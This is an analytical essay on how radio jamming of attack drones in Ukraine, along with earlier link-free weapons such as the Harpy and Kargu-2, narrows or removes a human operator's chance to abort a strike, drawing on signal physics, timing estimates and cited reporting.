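# Jamming, Autonomous Terminal Guidance and the Loss of the Chance to Abort a Strike

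## The last seconds of a strike, and what jamming does to them

Many modern weapons depend on a radio link to the person who launched them. The operator uses this link to steer the weapon, see what it is approaching, and turn it away before it hits if necessary. Jamming means deliberately transmitting radio energy to drown out such a link. In the war that followed Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, both armies routinely jam each other's attack drones, and both now field some drones that can finish an attack after losing the link. Soldiers, engineers and ethicists disagree about whether anybody can still stop a strike once the link is lost.

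In this debate, an abort stops an attack between launch and impact by making the weapon turn away, disarm or destroy itself. A recall is an abort that a human orders during flight, so it needs a working link to the weapon. A weapon can also abort without a link if engineers give it an onboard abort rule, a condition set before launch under which it breaks off the attack by itself.

### One attack from launch to impact

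The weapon at the centre of the dispute is the FPV ("first-person view") drone, an attack drone that its operator flies using the view from its camera. In *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*, Jajcay (2025), who spent six months on a Ukrainian drone team, writes that an ordinary one has four propellers on a frame 7 to 12 inches across, carries an explosive charge of up to 1.5 kilograms, and costs about $500 per sortie. The operator wears video goggles and may sit as far as 10 km away.

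In good conditions, a strike takes about 15 minutes from request to impact. The drones Jajcay's team used had no compass, satellite receiver or inertial navigation system. The operator navigated by knowing the terrain and following spoken directions from a navigator, who could usually see both the operator's view and the view from reconnaissance drones.

The operator of a hand-flown drone relies on two radio signals. The command uplink carries the operator's stick movements to the drone, and the video downlink carries the camera's picture back. They travel on separate channels, as Ukrainska Pravda's *A shield against FPV drones* (2025) explains, and one can fail while the other works. A recall needs no special command. The operator sees something wrong in the video and steers the drone aside, so an informed recall needs both signals.

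The terminal phase is the last part of the flight, when the weapon closes on its target. An FPV drone flies this phase fast and low. *Electronic Warfare Reshapes Ukraine’s Battles* (adamfoxie, 2024) describes missions near Kreminna by a Ukrainian pilot known as DJ, who flew at more than 60 miles per hour (about 100 km/h) and lost the signal to Russian jamming on the first two attempts.

### Why links fail near the target

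A jammer attacks the receiver rather than the transmitter. *EW 102* (Adamy, 2004), a textbook on electronic warfare, makes this the starting point for any jamming problem. To block the operator's commands, a jammer must overpower them at the uplink's receiver, which is on the drone. The downlink's receiver is on the ground with the operator, so spoiling the picture requires getting enough power there.

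Distance decides most of the contest. In free space a radio signal spreads over an ever larger sphere, and the power that reaches an antenna falls with the square of the distance. The same is true of the jammer's signal. Dividing one by the other gives the jamming-to-signal ratio at the receiver:

J/S = (P_J / P_T) × (d_T / d_J)²

P_J is the jammer's power and P_T the power of the wanted transmitter, each including antenna gain, the extra strength from focusing the signal in one direction. The distances d_J and d_T run from the jammer and the transmitter to the receiver. The formula assumes that the receiving antenna picks up both signals equally well, which is fair for many small drones because they carry simple all-round antennas, according to *Exposing UAS Vulnerabilities via Electronic Warfare (EW)*, a university textbook chapter. Engineers usually give the ratio in decibels (dB), ten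 times its base-10 logarithm, so 10 dB means a factor of ten and 20 dB a factor of a hundred. JED's *Jamming Efficacy of Communications Links* notes that jamming usually fails below 0 dB, where the jammer's signal is weaker than the wanted one.

Suppose the jammer and the operator transmit at equal power, with the operator 10 km from the drone and the jammer 100 m from it. The operator is 100 times farther away, and received power falls with the square of distance, so the jammer's signal is 10,000 times (40 dB) stronger at the drone. The operator would need 10,000 times the power to match it. In the table, the jammer is right beside the target and the operator is still 10 km away. The table also shows the time left before impact at 100 km/h.

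| Drone's distance from target and jammer | J/S at the drone | Time to impact |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 m | 20 dB | 36 s |
| 500 m | 26 dB | 18 s |
| 300 m | 30 dB | 11 s |
| 100 m | 40 dB | 3.6 s |

Taken literally, the formula implies that a jammer would overpower the operator's signal from kilometres away, but real jammers have a much shorter reach. Ukrainska Pravda gives 200 to 300 m as the usual protective radius of an all-round jammer, and *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, gives the same figure for the portable Russian devices that guard valuable equipment. At that range the formula, assuming equal transmitter power, already gives the jammer an advantage of 30 to 34 dB, so links that still work must be making up a factor of a thousand or more. Part of the difference arises because many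 jammers spread their power over a wide band of frequencies, while the operator puts all of it into one channel. Terrain and better antennas presumably account for some of the rest. The jammer's advantage still grows by 6 dB each time the drone's distance to it halves, and a drone has to keep closing that distance to reach a defended target.

Flying low also weakens the link. In the formula JED uses for antennas near the ground, the signal falls with the fourth power of distance, and the operator's signal loses a further 6 dB each time the drone's height halves. Buildings and hills weaken it more. Jajcay describes operators who coped by climbing, pointing the drone at the target while they still had control, and hoping that inertia would carry it there. Once they lost control, they could no longer abort the strike, even without a jammer or artificial intelligence involved.

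Jamming tends to disrupt the drone's video less than the operator's commands. In the worked example, the jammer beside the target and the drone's video transmitter are both roughly 10 km from the operator's receiver. With equal powers, the jamming-to-signal ratio is therefore near 0 dB on the downlink, compared with 40 dB on the uplink. An operator can thus have a usable view of the target but no way to turn the drone. Ukrainska Pravda reproduces footage from a jammed Russian drone with the message RXLOSS across the image, which means that the drone has lost its controller's signal, although someone was still receiving the image. JED ranks one-way traffic as the jammer's second-best result, after complete silence, but losing the uplink alone prevents recall just as completely as losing both links. If only the downlink failed, the operator could still divert the drone, but only on suspicion,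 without seeing the target.

### How long the abort window is

A drone flying at 100 km/h covers about 28 m every second, so the last 500 m take 18 seconds. To abort the strike in that time, the operator has to notice a reason to stop it, decide, and send the command, and the drone has to turn.

The turn sets a limit that no radio can remove. Take a drone that can accelerate sideways at 10 m/s², about the pull of gravity, and ask it to miss by 10 m. Sideways distance is half the acceleration times the time squared, which gives about 1.4 seconds, and in 1.4 seconds the drone flies 39 m forward. Inside those last 39 m a perfect link makes no difference. (A 10 m miss may also be too little to spare a bystander if the charge still goes off.)

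CSIS lists signal lags of two to three seconds among the difficulties that FPV operators face, and at this speed the drone flies another 56 to 83 m in that time. The operator therefore has to send the last useful command when the drone is roughly 95 to 120 m from the target, which leaves about 14 of the 18 seconds for seeing and deciding. If the target is driving towards the drone at a combined speed of 150 km/h, they close the 500 m in 12 seconds.

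If a jammer breaks the uplink at 300 m, the operator has 7 of the original 18 seconds before losing control, or 11 seconds if the link breaks at 200 m, minus the delay in either case. On these numbers, local jamming removes about half of the window. The operator loses the later half, when the picture is clearest and a mistake about who is standing there is easiest to see.

The chance to abort a strike protects people only if the operator is willing to use it. Bellini (2026), in *Russian drone pilot had 15 seconds*, reports that a Russian FPV pilot had a young civilian in view for 15 seconds and struck anyway. The link did not fail in this case. Russian military channels celebrated the footage as the elimination of enemy forces.

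Fast weapons leave far less time to abort. A missile at 250 m/s crosses the last 500 m in 2 seconds. With the drone's sideways acceleration, it would need 354 m to miss by 10 m. Even a missile that could turn ten times as hard would need 112 m, which leaves a human about a second and a half to see the problem, decide and send the command. Recalling such a missile this late is close to impossible even without jamming, so jamming takes away a late chance to abort mainly from slow weapons.

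### What a weapon does without its operator

A link is lost when weapon and operator can no longer exchange usable signals, whether because of jamming, terrain or a fault. A plain FPV drone then crashes, or flies home if it has that function. Enemy jamming brought down 31 percent of the sorties that Jajcay recorded, while 43 percent hit their intended target. Jamming a hand-flown drone therefore removes the chance of recall and usually prevents the strike as well. A more autonomous aircraft can still strike after the chance of recall is gone. *UAV Traffic Management* (2022), a survey of drone communications, observes that an autonomous drone that loses its control and video links carries on with its mission, but the people on the ground can no longer intervene.

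The simplest way to get that result in an attack drone is target lock, where the operator picks a target on the screen and the weapon then follows it alone. When the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law demonstrated this to CSIS, the pilot found a moving truck and flipped a switch, a red square closed around the truck, and software on the drone took over the flying. Target lock is meant to let the pilot do this from outside the jammer's radius. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* describes an intercepted video in which RXLOSS appears several times before a menu with guidance prompts comes up. According to CSIS, such software recognises targets from about 1 km away on average in combat. If the operator locked on at that distance, their judgement would be 36 seconds old at impact, and nobody could revise it if the link failed straight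 after the lock.

Autonomous target acquisition goes further than terminal guidance, because the weapon itself finds and chooses a target of a type, or in an area, set before launch. The Pentagon draws its main line between the two. It defines a weapon as semi-autonomous if it engages only targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected, and as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* contrasts early versions of the American Switchblade 600, which could pursue a selected target after losing the link, with the Russian V2U, which can reportedly select its own targets.

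The difference between target lock and autonomous acquisition matters because it affects what is lost when jamming blocks a recall. With target lock, a human has already looked at the particular truck and judged it, but can no longer call off the strike if it turns out to be an ambulance or a child runs up to it. With autonomous acquisition, the recall might have been the first time a human judged the target at all. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) similarly argues that autonomy should be assessed function by function, and that a system that tracks a target a human has already identified is much less fraught than one that finds the target itself.

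Under consent control, an attack stops unless a human confirms it, while under veto control it goes ahead unless a human cancels it. Military writers often call these "human in the loop" and "human on the loop". The same hardware can work either way. Just Security cites the Altius drones, which the American company Anduril has marketed with an operator "on the loop". But Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must still decide whether to engage or abort once the drone has found a possible target.

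A jammed weapon under consent control does not attack, because it never receives the operator's approval, whereas one under veto control attacks because the operator's veto cannot reach it. Target lock combines the two arrangements. The operator consents once, at the moment of the lock, and after that can veto the strike, if at all, only while the uplink lasts.

### The two positions

One side of the dispute argues that because jamming defeats hand-flown weapons in the last seconds of a strike, militaries automate those seconds, and later the search for targets too, until nobody can call the strike off. McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, worries that battlefield incentives will push human targeting aside completely. Press reports from the same year describe the pressure to automate. Valle (2026), in the Norwegian article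 *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina*, reports that jamming is forcing AI drones into use. 24 Канал's *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* (2026) reports that Ukraine increasingly relies on drones that complete the attack after Russian jamming has cut the operator off, and LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026) considers why jamming may be losing its effect on drones with AI guidance.

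The opposing view is that the lost link has technical remedies. Relay drones, frequency-hopping radios and fibre-optic drones, which trail a glass cable that radio jamming cannot affect, can keep the operator connected for longer, and onboard abort rules can apply when no signal gets through. On this view, jamming need not remove the chance to abort, because a military that wants to keep it can pay for these measures. CSIS found that Ukrainian forces still reserved engagement decisions for humans and let operators override autonomous functions. Valle describes drones that pilots fly by hand until the final stretch, and adds that full autonomy may be technically possible but is hardly desirable militarily.

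## Link-free weapons and the first form of the argument, 1990s to 2021

Weapons that nobody could call off existed decades before the FPV drone, without modern AI or enemy jamming. The argument that jamming would make such weapons normal came later, in American writing from 2018 and 2019 about drones that had so far flown without interference.

### The Harpy

The Harpy is a loitering munition, a weapon that circles over an area until an operator or its own sensor directs it onto a target. Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI) developed it in the 1980s to destroy air-defence radars. Its seeker is a radio receiver that detects a radar's transmissions and measures their direction. The munition then steers towards the source and dives on it. IAI's sales brochure *HARPY* (2025) calls the weapon "fully autonomous and independent" and says it performs every step from search to destruction.

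Its crew fires it from the ground into a target area, where it can stay for up to nine hours, according to a press account by James Vincent that Rešlová reprints in *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a Red Cross teaching case. The long wait lets it strike when radar crews, who often switch off their sets to avoid giving away their position, switch them on again. IAI advertises that the launching crew needs no prior intelligence about where the target is. The last human judgement may therefore concern an area rather than a particular radar, and it may be nine hours old at impact, compared with 36 seconds for an FPV drone locked on at 1 km.

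When the Harpy is used this way, the side that launched it cannot recall it. The enemy radar's crew have the most influence over the attack, because they can switch the radar off and hope to outlast the weapon.

This is easier to accept when the only targets are radars. Zachary Kallenborn, an analyst of autonomous weapons, told Vincent that a child walking down the street will not have a high-powered radar in a backpack. A radar signal is good evidence that a radar is there, but it doesn't show who is standing next to it, and those are the people a late recall might have saved.

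According to Just Security, the Harpy has arguably been autonomous under the Pentagon's definition since the early 1990s. Bode and Watts (2023) caution in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* that it remains unclear whether anyone has fielded it in an autonomous mode. The Harpy is therefore firm evidence that engineers could build such a weapon by the 1990s, but weaker evidence that commanders were willing to use it autonomously.

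### Missiles with and without a datalink

Some missiles lock on to their target before launch, while the crew can still check what the seeker has found. Others, including cruise missiles with image-matching seekers, lock on after launch. The War Zone, a defence news site, traces image matching to older versions of the American Tomahawk, which compared the ground below with pictures in their memory. Planners load a specific target, or a few alternates, and the missile attacks if the view matches and otherwise aborts.

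That is an old onboard abort rule, but it guards against only one kind of mistake. The missile breaks off only if it cannot recognise the target, so it may still strike the right building when a bus is parked beside it. Better seekers also make such aborts rarer. The War Zone notes that newer missiles can pick out their target in conditions that would have made older ones abort or miss.

Other missiles keep a human in the loop through a datalink, a two-way radio connection that sends the seeker's picture to an operator and the operator's commands to the missile. In most cases an aircraft, usually the one that launched the missile, must be within line of sight of it during the attack run. Newer Tomahawks can use a satellite link instead, but their basic guidance works without one.

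| Weapon | What leads it to the target | Who or what can abort it in flight |
|---|---|---|
| Harpy in autonomous mode | Radar emissions in the search area | Nobody on the launching side |
| Image-matching missile without a datalink | Stored pictures of one or a few targets | The missile's software, if nothing matches |
| Missile with a human in the loop | The seeker's picture and the operator's commands | The operator, while the link lasts |
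| Loitering munition with a camera and datalink | A target that the operator approves | The operator, while the link lasts |

Most loitering munitions that followed the Harpy put a person back in control. Bode and Watts, whose catalogue covers 24 of them, report that makers advertise most as having an operator who authorises the strike, watches through a two-way link and can abort the attack if conditions change. A person guides IAI's Harop through its camera. Janes' *IAI announces new Mini Harpy loitering munition* describes how the company's Mini Harpy combines this camera guidance with the Harpy's ability to lock on to radars. IAI lists both a fully autonomous and a human-in-the-loop mode for the Mini Harpy, so whether it can be recalled depends on which mode its crew uses.

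### CODE and the thin link

American drones of the same period depended on people far more than the Harpy did. DARPA's *Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment* describes aircraft that need continuous control by a pilot and a sensor operator, supported by many analysts. Atherton (2018), in *To understand autonomous weapons, think about electronic warfare*, pointed out that such missions were possible only because there were no hostile aircraft and no radio interference.

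In April 2014 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, launched the Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment (CODE) programme for drones that would work together despite jamming and degraded communications (Military & Aerospace Electronics, *DARPA launches CODE program for UAVs to share information and work together*, 2014). In a notice to industry, *Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment (CODE)* (2015), DARPA complained that its missiles could not adapt to a changing situation and that its drones depended too heavily on their operators. It wanted software that would let aircraft locate targets for one another, share information and divide up tasks. The programme manager, Jean-Charles Ledé, compared the aircraft to wolves hunting in packs with minimal communication, but said they would be under "a single human mission supervisor" (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Cracking the Collaborative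 Autonomy CODE*).

Jamming was only part of the reason. The 2015 notice also cites the size and expense of drone crews, which would be a problem even without any jamming.

Under CODE's specifications, developers were to count on no more than 50 kilobits per second back to a human commander, about the speed of a 1990s telephone modem. Paul Scharre, author of *Army of None*, told Atherton he thought this could in principle carry a snapshot of a military object every other second.

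Two seconds at 50 kilobits per second allows 100 kilobits per snapshot. If compression reduces a photograph to about one bit per pixel, the supervisor gets an image of roughly 365 by 274 pixels. If that image spans 100 m of ground, each pixel covers 27 cm and a 7 m truck is 26 pixels long, probably enough to recognise it as a truck. A one-metre red cross on its roof would be less than four pixels wide. Narrowing the view to 20 m would make the cross 18 pixels wide and easy to see, but a person standing 15 m from the truck would then be outside the picture.

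The pictures also arrive late. Each takes two seconds to send and stays on the screen for two more until the next replaces it, so the supervisor always sees a scene two to four seconds old. A missile flying at 250 m/s covers 500 m to 1 km in that time. If six aircraft shared the link equally, each could send a picture only every 12 seconds.

A supervisor could still use this link to approve a target before the attack run, assign a search area or cancel a mission. Even a 1,000-bit abort order, with room for a code to prove that it is genuine, would take only a fiftieth of a second to send if the link had the same capacity in the other direction. Knowing when to send it is harder, because somebody raising their hands to surrender or walking out of a doorway may appear in one coarse frame or in none.

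When the picture is this poor, the choice between consent and veto control matters even while the link works. A supervisor whose consent is required can withhold it when a frame is unclear, but one with only a veto may see nothing to object to. CODE's published aims, which include a single supervisor, are compatible with either arrangement.

### The argument and its premises

The best-known early version of the argument is Tom Stefanick's "AI in the Aether", a chapter of *The Global Race for Technological Superiority* (Rugge, 2019), which the Italian institute ISPI published with Brookings, a Washington think tank. Stefanick wrote that as jamming improves, planners will have to choose between letting fleets of remotely piloted vehicles become ineffective and moving some decisions on board. He named CODE as one response. According to the online summary, Brookings' *AI in the aether*, better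 jamming will create a "technical imperative for greater autonomy".

Stefanick suggested that jam-proof communications and navigation might preserve human control of remote weapons, but that pursuing them would mean a technological race between jammers and radios. He also saw a paradox for NATO, which he thought needed strong electronic warfare to deter Russia even though effective jamming makes human control of remote weapons unreliable. His argument did not depend on recent AI such as neural networks, since many older kinds of algorithm can also run an autonomous system.

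Spelled out and carried through to the loss of recall, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Jamming will deny the radio link near the target.
2. A weapon without a link must either break off or continue.
3. Commanders will prefer weapons that continue.
4. To continue, a weapon must find its target by itself.
5. So nobody will be able to recall it.

The first premise fails wherever some link survives. CODE's planners expected jamming to leave them a little capacity, which is enough for an abort order. Daniels (2026), in *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, advises the US military to presume that connectivity in most future operations will be "poor or nonexistent". The difference between the two is decisive for recall, because a poor link may still carry the order to stop.

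The second premise omits the option of waiting. The War Zone describes drones that lose their link and then either enter a holding pattern to try to regain it or fly to a point chosen in advance. Either option suits an aircraft with fuel to spare, but not an FPV drone three seconds from impact. A weapon can also continue conditionally, like the image-matching missile, which attacks only if the view matches.

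Premise 3 is a prediction about how people will behave, and much of the dispute depends on it. Stefanick gives a good reason for it, which is that a fleet made useless by jamming is a waste of money. But commanders also have to answer for strikes on civilians and on their own troops, and they work under rules such as the 2012 US directive on autonomy in weapons. The loitering munitions that came after the Harpy are some evidence against the premise, since makers mostly advertised them as having a human in the loop. That evidence is limited because advertising can differ from battlefield practice, and because many drone missions of those years met little interference, so Ukraine after 2022 would be a harder test.

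The fourth premise is wrong as it stands. A weapon with target lock, such as the Switchblade, continues towards a target that a human has picked. So does the Iranian-designed Shahed-136, which, according to The War Zone, flies to fixed coordinates with nobody guiding it. Onboard acquisition is necessary only when the link fails before a human has picked a target, or when the target has moved and the weapon must find it again.

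The conclusion still holds without premise 4, however, because nobody can recall a weapon that keeps flying without a link, whether a person or a program chose its target. Even if every premise were true, the argument would show only that humans lose the ability to recall the weapon. An onboard abort rule could still stop the attack, provided somebody had foreseen the reason for stopping it.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

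A 2021 report from Libya seemed to describe the first case of a modern drone attacking people on the battlefield without a link. In the spring of 2020, forces of the Government of National Accord, with Turkish support, drove Khalifa Haftar's troops back from Tripoli. The government's forces had the Kargu-2, a 7 kg quadcopter from the Turkish company STM with a range of 10 km and a flight time of 30 minutes.

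The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which monitored the arms embargo, wrote that combat drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down and remotely engaged convoys and retreating fighters. It added that the autonomous systems were "programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the ...".

Much of the coverage went further than these sentences. Because of the word "or", the passage does not specify which weapon hit whom. A weapon that does not require a link may still have one, so the second sentence describes what the Kargu-2 could do, not how it was used. The panel gives no date for any particular Kargu-2 attack, and the grammar of the passage ties the "significant casualties" to Haftar's Pantsir air-defence systems. Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), a legal analysis,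 also notes that the panel does not say for certain that such weapons killed anybody.

STM denied the story. Its chief executive, Güleryüz, said that the drone cannot select and attack a target unless an operator pushes a button. According to EurAsian Times, he also said that the operator can cancel the attack at any time before impact, but this is possible only while the drone can receive the order. İsmail Demir, a senior Turkish defence official, also rejected the report, saying in TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report* that the armed forces' procedure for giving the final order is unambiguous.

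The company's earlier advertising is hard to reconcile with its denial. Bode and Watts found that in 2018 STM was promoting the Kargu with "both autonomous and manual modes", and that after the UN report it described the drone's autonomy as limited to navigation. They think that probably only the wording changed. The earlier advertising is not conclusive, though, since one feature it promoted was autonomous attack on coordinates that the operator had entered, which involves no search for a target. STM has since returned to stronger claims. It calls a newer Kargu, with a seeker that detects radio transmitters, "fully autonomous" (STM), and a video from STM (2025) shows six Kargus dividing themselves between a mock vehicle and a group of mock personnel. Neither shows what software the drones in Libya were running in 2020.

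Experts disagreed at the time about whether the UN report showed autonomous use. Kallenborn told Vincent that it "heavily implies" this. Jack McDonald, a war studies lecturer at King's College London, accepted that the Kargu-2 could operate autonomously but saw no proof that it had, and pointed out that howitzers and long-range missiles were in use in the same fighting. Kallenborn acknowledged that a Kargu-2 attacking by itself looks exactly like one under manual control. A log from the drone or a record of its radio traffic might distinguish the two, but wreckage or video of the impact normally would not.

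The Libyan case would be weak support for the jamming argument even if such a log were found. The panel reports jamming in the same paragraph, but it was the Turkish-made Koral, on the same side as the Kargu-2, jamming Haftar's drones. The panel does not describe anyone jamming the Kargu-2. If a Kargu-2 did attack without a link, its users may have chosen to do without one, as the Harpy's designers had.

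## Jamming in Ukraine and the first target-lock drones, 2022 to 2024

Jamming was certainly used against drones in Ukraine, whereas nobody showed that it played any part in the Kargu-2's attack in Libya. By 2024 Ukrainian companies were selling modules that fly a drone's last few hundred metres without the pilot. How many drones jamming stopped, and how many strikes succeeded because of the modules, is much less certain.

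### What jamming cost

The earliest estimate of Ukraine's drone losses comes from *Preliminary Lessons in Conventional Warfighting from Russia's Invasion of Ukraine*, a study by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank in London. It reports that Ukraine lost 90 percent of the drones it used between February and July 2022, and that electronic warfare, which includes jamming, was the main defence against drones. RUSI based the study on operational data from the Ukrainian General Staff that it could not publish, and describes the study as testimony rather than academic work.

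Jack Watling, a co-author, wrote that a quadcopter lasted three flights on average and a fixed-wing drone six. If the risk was the same on every flight, a quadcopter had about a one-in-three chance of being lost each time and a fixed-wing drone about one in six. The 90 percent is therefore the share of the fleet that was eventually lost, and the risk on any single flight was much lower. These figures are also of little use for judging losses of FPV drones, which are not meant to come back.

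The most quoted number appeared a year later, when Watling and Reynolds (2023), in *Meatgrinder*, put Ukrainian losses at about 10,000 drones a month. UAS Vision, a drone news site, pointed out that the figure came from three unnamed Ukrainian officers and had no breakdown by model. It is therefore unclear whether the figure includes attack drones that blew up on their targets as intended. It is also not a count of jammed drones, because Watling and Reynolds say only that Russian interference with navigation contributed to the losses.

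Yuri Shchyhol, head of Ukraine's state communications service, gave a far lower figure in August 2023. He said Ukraine was losing 40 to 45 reconnaissance drones a day, which comes to 1,200 to 1,350 a month. It was unclear whether RUSI had overstated the losses or officials were playing them down, according to Business Insider's *Russia and Ukraine are filling the sky with drones* (2023). The figures may differ partly because Shchyhol spoke only of reconnaissance drones.

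The evidence on how densely Russia deployed its jammers is somewhat better, because Watling and Reynolds compared accounts from soldiers in different sectors. They found about one major electronic warfare system for every 10 km of front, usually some 7 km behind it. That would make about 120 systems along the roughly 1,200 km where the armies were fighting, although the defences were uneven. Ukrainian forces also believed that each Russian line infantry platoon had at least one anti-drone system, usually including a directional jammer. Carnegie Endowment (2024) found that Russia greatly expanded its electronic warfare in the second year of the war.

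In the last seconds of a strike, small jammers matter more than big ones because a jammer beside the target is close to the incoming drone. The Christian Science Monitor's *Ukraine's AI drones are now actively deployed in combat*, a Reuters report from October 2024, describes how jammers that had once protected only the most valuable equipment became common in trenches and on ordinary vehicles. FPV pilots then had to expect a jammer at almost any target worth hitting. Colonel Vadym Sukharevskyi, who commanded Ukraine's drone forces, told CSIS that friendly jamming often interfered with Ukrainian drones too.

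This evidence strongly supports the premise that jamming will deny the link near the target, though RUSI concluded in 2022 that the radio spectrum in modern war is "unlikely to be denied, but it is continually disrupted". A pilot who loses the link for three seconds in the middle of the flight may get it back, but a link lost for the last three seconds will not return before the flight ends.

A Ukrainian official told Reuters in July 2024 that the share of FPV drone missions that hit their target had fallen to between 30 and 50 percent in most units, mainly because of jamming, and could be as low as 10 percent for new pilots. Operators interviewed by CSIS gave lower figures. They said that missions with small, cheap FPV drones usually succeeded 10 to 15 percent of the time, and that only highly skilled pilots reached 30 to 50 percent. Neither account includes a count of sorties. Jajcay's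 record is a tally, but it covers only one team. Some misses were due to terrain or pilot skill rather than jamming.

### How target lock works

With target lock, the pilot still flies by hand to the target area and finds the target on the video. Manufacturers told CSIS that the VGI-9 is one of the most widely used systems. It shows the pilot an enlarged view in a corner of the screen and a signal-to-noise reading. The pilot then centers the target in the picture and switches to attack.

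From that moment the software repeats the same loop until impact. It stores the appearance of the marked patch of the image and searches each new frame for the closest match. If the match lies left of centre, the drone steers left, and if it lies low, the drone descends. At 30 frames a second, a drone flying at 100 km/h covers a little under a metre between frames, so the target usually shifts only slightly and the software can search near its last position. The loop needs no radio signal, so the attack continues if the link drops.

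*AI-powered module for autonomous FPV last-mile navigation*, from the Ukrainian maker Abto Software, describes two ways to track a target. One uses a neural network to learn the target's features and outline. The other follows selected points in the image, which helps when a camouflaged target has no clear outline. According to CSIS, the module from The Fourth Law uses one algorithm to track the target, a second to fly the drone, and a neural network to keep redrawing the target's boundaries.

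A tracker can keep a truck in the centre of the picture without being able to tell it from an ambulance. Recognising objects is a separate function, and some drones of the period had both. Euromaidan Press' *They evolve* (2024) reports an April 2024 test by Wild Hornets, a Ukrainian drone maker, in which software detected vehicles and infantry in the video and the operator chose one by pressing a button. Some later drones select targets without an operator.

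A pilot choosing a target through a cheap wide-angle camera may see only an indistinct shape. If the camera has a 90-degree field of view and a picture 640 pixels wide, the picture spans 1,000 m at a distance of 500 m, so each pixel covers about 1.6 m. A 7 m truck seen from the side is four or five pixels long, and a person standing next to it is about one pixel tall. At 100 m the same person is six pixels tall, but a jammer with a reach of 200 m has already cut the uplink. Enlarging part of the picture doesn't add detail. A narrower lens or a sharper camera does, and systems that recognise vehicles from 1 km away presumably have one or the other.

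Some modules can also fly a drone across a jammed area without attacking anything. When the VGI-9's pilot switches on cruise control, the drone holds its height, speed and direction until it leaves the jammed area, and the pilot can then take over again and look for a target. Militarnyi's *Dwarf Engineering Presents Narsil Drone Homing Module* describes a similar cruise mode, followed by a final phase in which the drone homes on a point the pilot selected. Like a drone in a holding pattern, a drone in cruise control neither breaks off nor attacks, and the pilot can recall it once the signal returns. Cruise control helps only if the jamming is on the way to the target rather than at it.

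### When the tracker loses the target

The loop fails if the best match in a new frame is the wrong patch, or if nothing matches well. Smoke, a tree or another vehicle may hide the target. The target's appearance also changes as the drone approaches. A truck looks ten times as long from 50 m as it did from 500 m, and it may have turned, so the software must keep updating its record of what the truck looks like. It stops recognising the truck if it updates too slowly, but updating too readily can add a piece of the background or a passing car to the record, which the software then follows instead.

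*Mission‑Autonomous Pixel Lock for FPV Drones*, a paper from the American camera maker Teledyne FLIR, states that simple lock-and-fly methods can work at short range in controlled conditions but struggle when the viewing angle changes quickly or something partly hides the target. The company sells a more elaborate system, so it has a reason to emphasize these limits, but the problem is familiar in computer vision.

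A drone that loses its target can be designed to fly on towards the target's last known position, search for something similar, climb away, disarm, or return control to the pilot. Only the last of these keeps a human in charge, and it needs a working link. Neither CSIS's description of the VGI-9 nor Abto's specification explains what those systems do after losing a target, although this may be the most important thing about them for anyone near the target.

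It is worse for the lock to slip to another object than to be lost altogether. If it moves from a military truck to the car overtaking it, the drone attacks something that no human chose. The drone was not designed to select targets, but the result for the person in the car is the same as if it had been. While the uplink and downlink both work, the pilot can see the marker jump and may be able to correct it. If the uplink is lost, the pilot can only watch, and if the downlink is lost, nobody will know that the lock moved.

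### Whether the pilot can break a lock

After the lock, the pilot can cancel the strike only if the link still holds and the module accepts an order to stop. There is little public evidence on whether the modules accept such orders.

The best evidence that a pilot can still abort after the lock is CSIS's general finding that Ukrainian practice lets operators override autonomous functions. But CSIS says that a VGI-9 pilot who still has a link after the lock keeps a "limited ability to make microadjustments", for example to steer towards the thinnest armour on a tank. Sparing a bystander would mean moving the point of impact much further than the metre or two that this takes. Abto also says that the operator can adjust the lock with the controller, and mentions no way to cancel it. Scroll.media's *Vyriy and The Fourth Law Launch Mass Production of Autonomous Drones* describes The Fourth Law's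 module, the TFL-1, as working on a "fire-and-forget principle". In the intercepted video that Euromaidan Press describes, the display changes from "Aim" to "Attacking" and the drone flies on without further input, but this doesn't show whether it would have ignored a further command.

Soldiers' public remarks also leave unclear whether a pilot can cancel a strike after lock. Colonel Ruslan Shevchuk, whose 58th Brigade began using the TFL-1 in March 2025, told UNITED24 Media that it helps to overcome jamming and to acquire and strike targets in difficult conditions. None of these accounts mentions a cancel command. Some modules probably have one, since the drone's receiver was accepting the pilot's commands a moment before the lock, and a pilot using The Fourth Law's module hands over control with a switch that could presumably be flipped back. Makers advertise hits, so their not mentioning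 cancellation is only weak evidence that it is impossible.

The answer greatly affects how long the operator is unable to abort a strike. The figures in the table are for a drone flying at 100 km/h and a jammer that cuts the uplink when the drone is 300 m from the target. They don't account for signal delay.

| Distance at lock | Time beyond recall if the pilot can break the lock | Time beyond recall if the pilot cannot |
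|---|---|---|
| 1,000 m | 11 s | 36 s |
| 500 m | 11 s | 18 s |
| 400 m | 11 s | 14 s |

The jammer ends the chance of recall in the middle column but makes no difference in the right-hand column, where the lock has already ended it. With a lock at 1 km, the missing cancel function removes 25 seconds of possible recall, and the jammer removes only 11. Leaving out that function is a design choice, and a maker could restore the 25 seconds in software without a better radio. The last 11 seconds are harder to recover, and a jammed hand-flown drone would probably have missed during that time.

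### Hit rates with and without guidance

The TFL-1 was less successful in combat than in early trials. According to UAS Vision's *$100 AI Upgrade Gives Ukrainian FPV Drones Last-Meter Accuracy in Heavy Jamming*, it guides an FPV drone over the final 400 to 500 m of its flight, costs under $100 and was in service with roughly 20 brigades. In early trials, all ten launches hit their targets. The Nemesis brigade then bought 100 units and reported success in about half of its first 20 combat uses.

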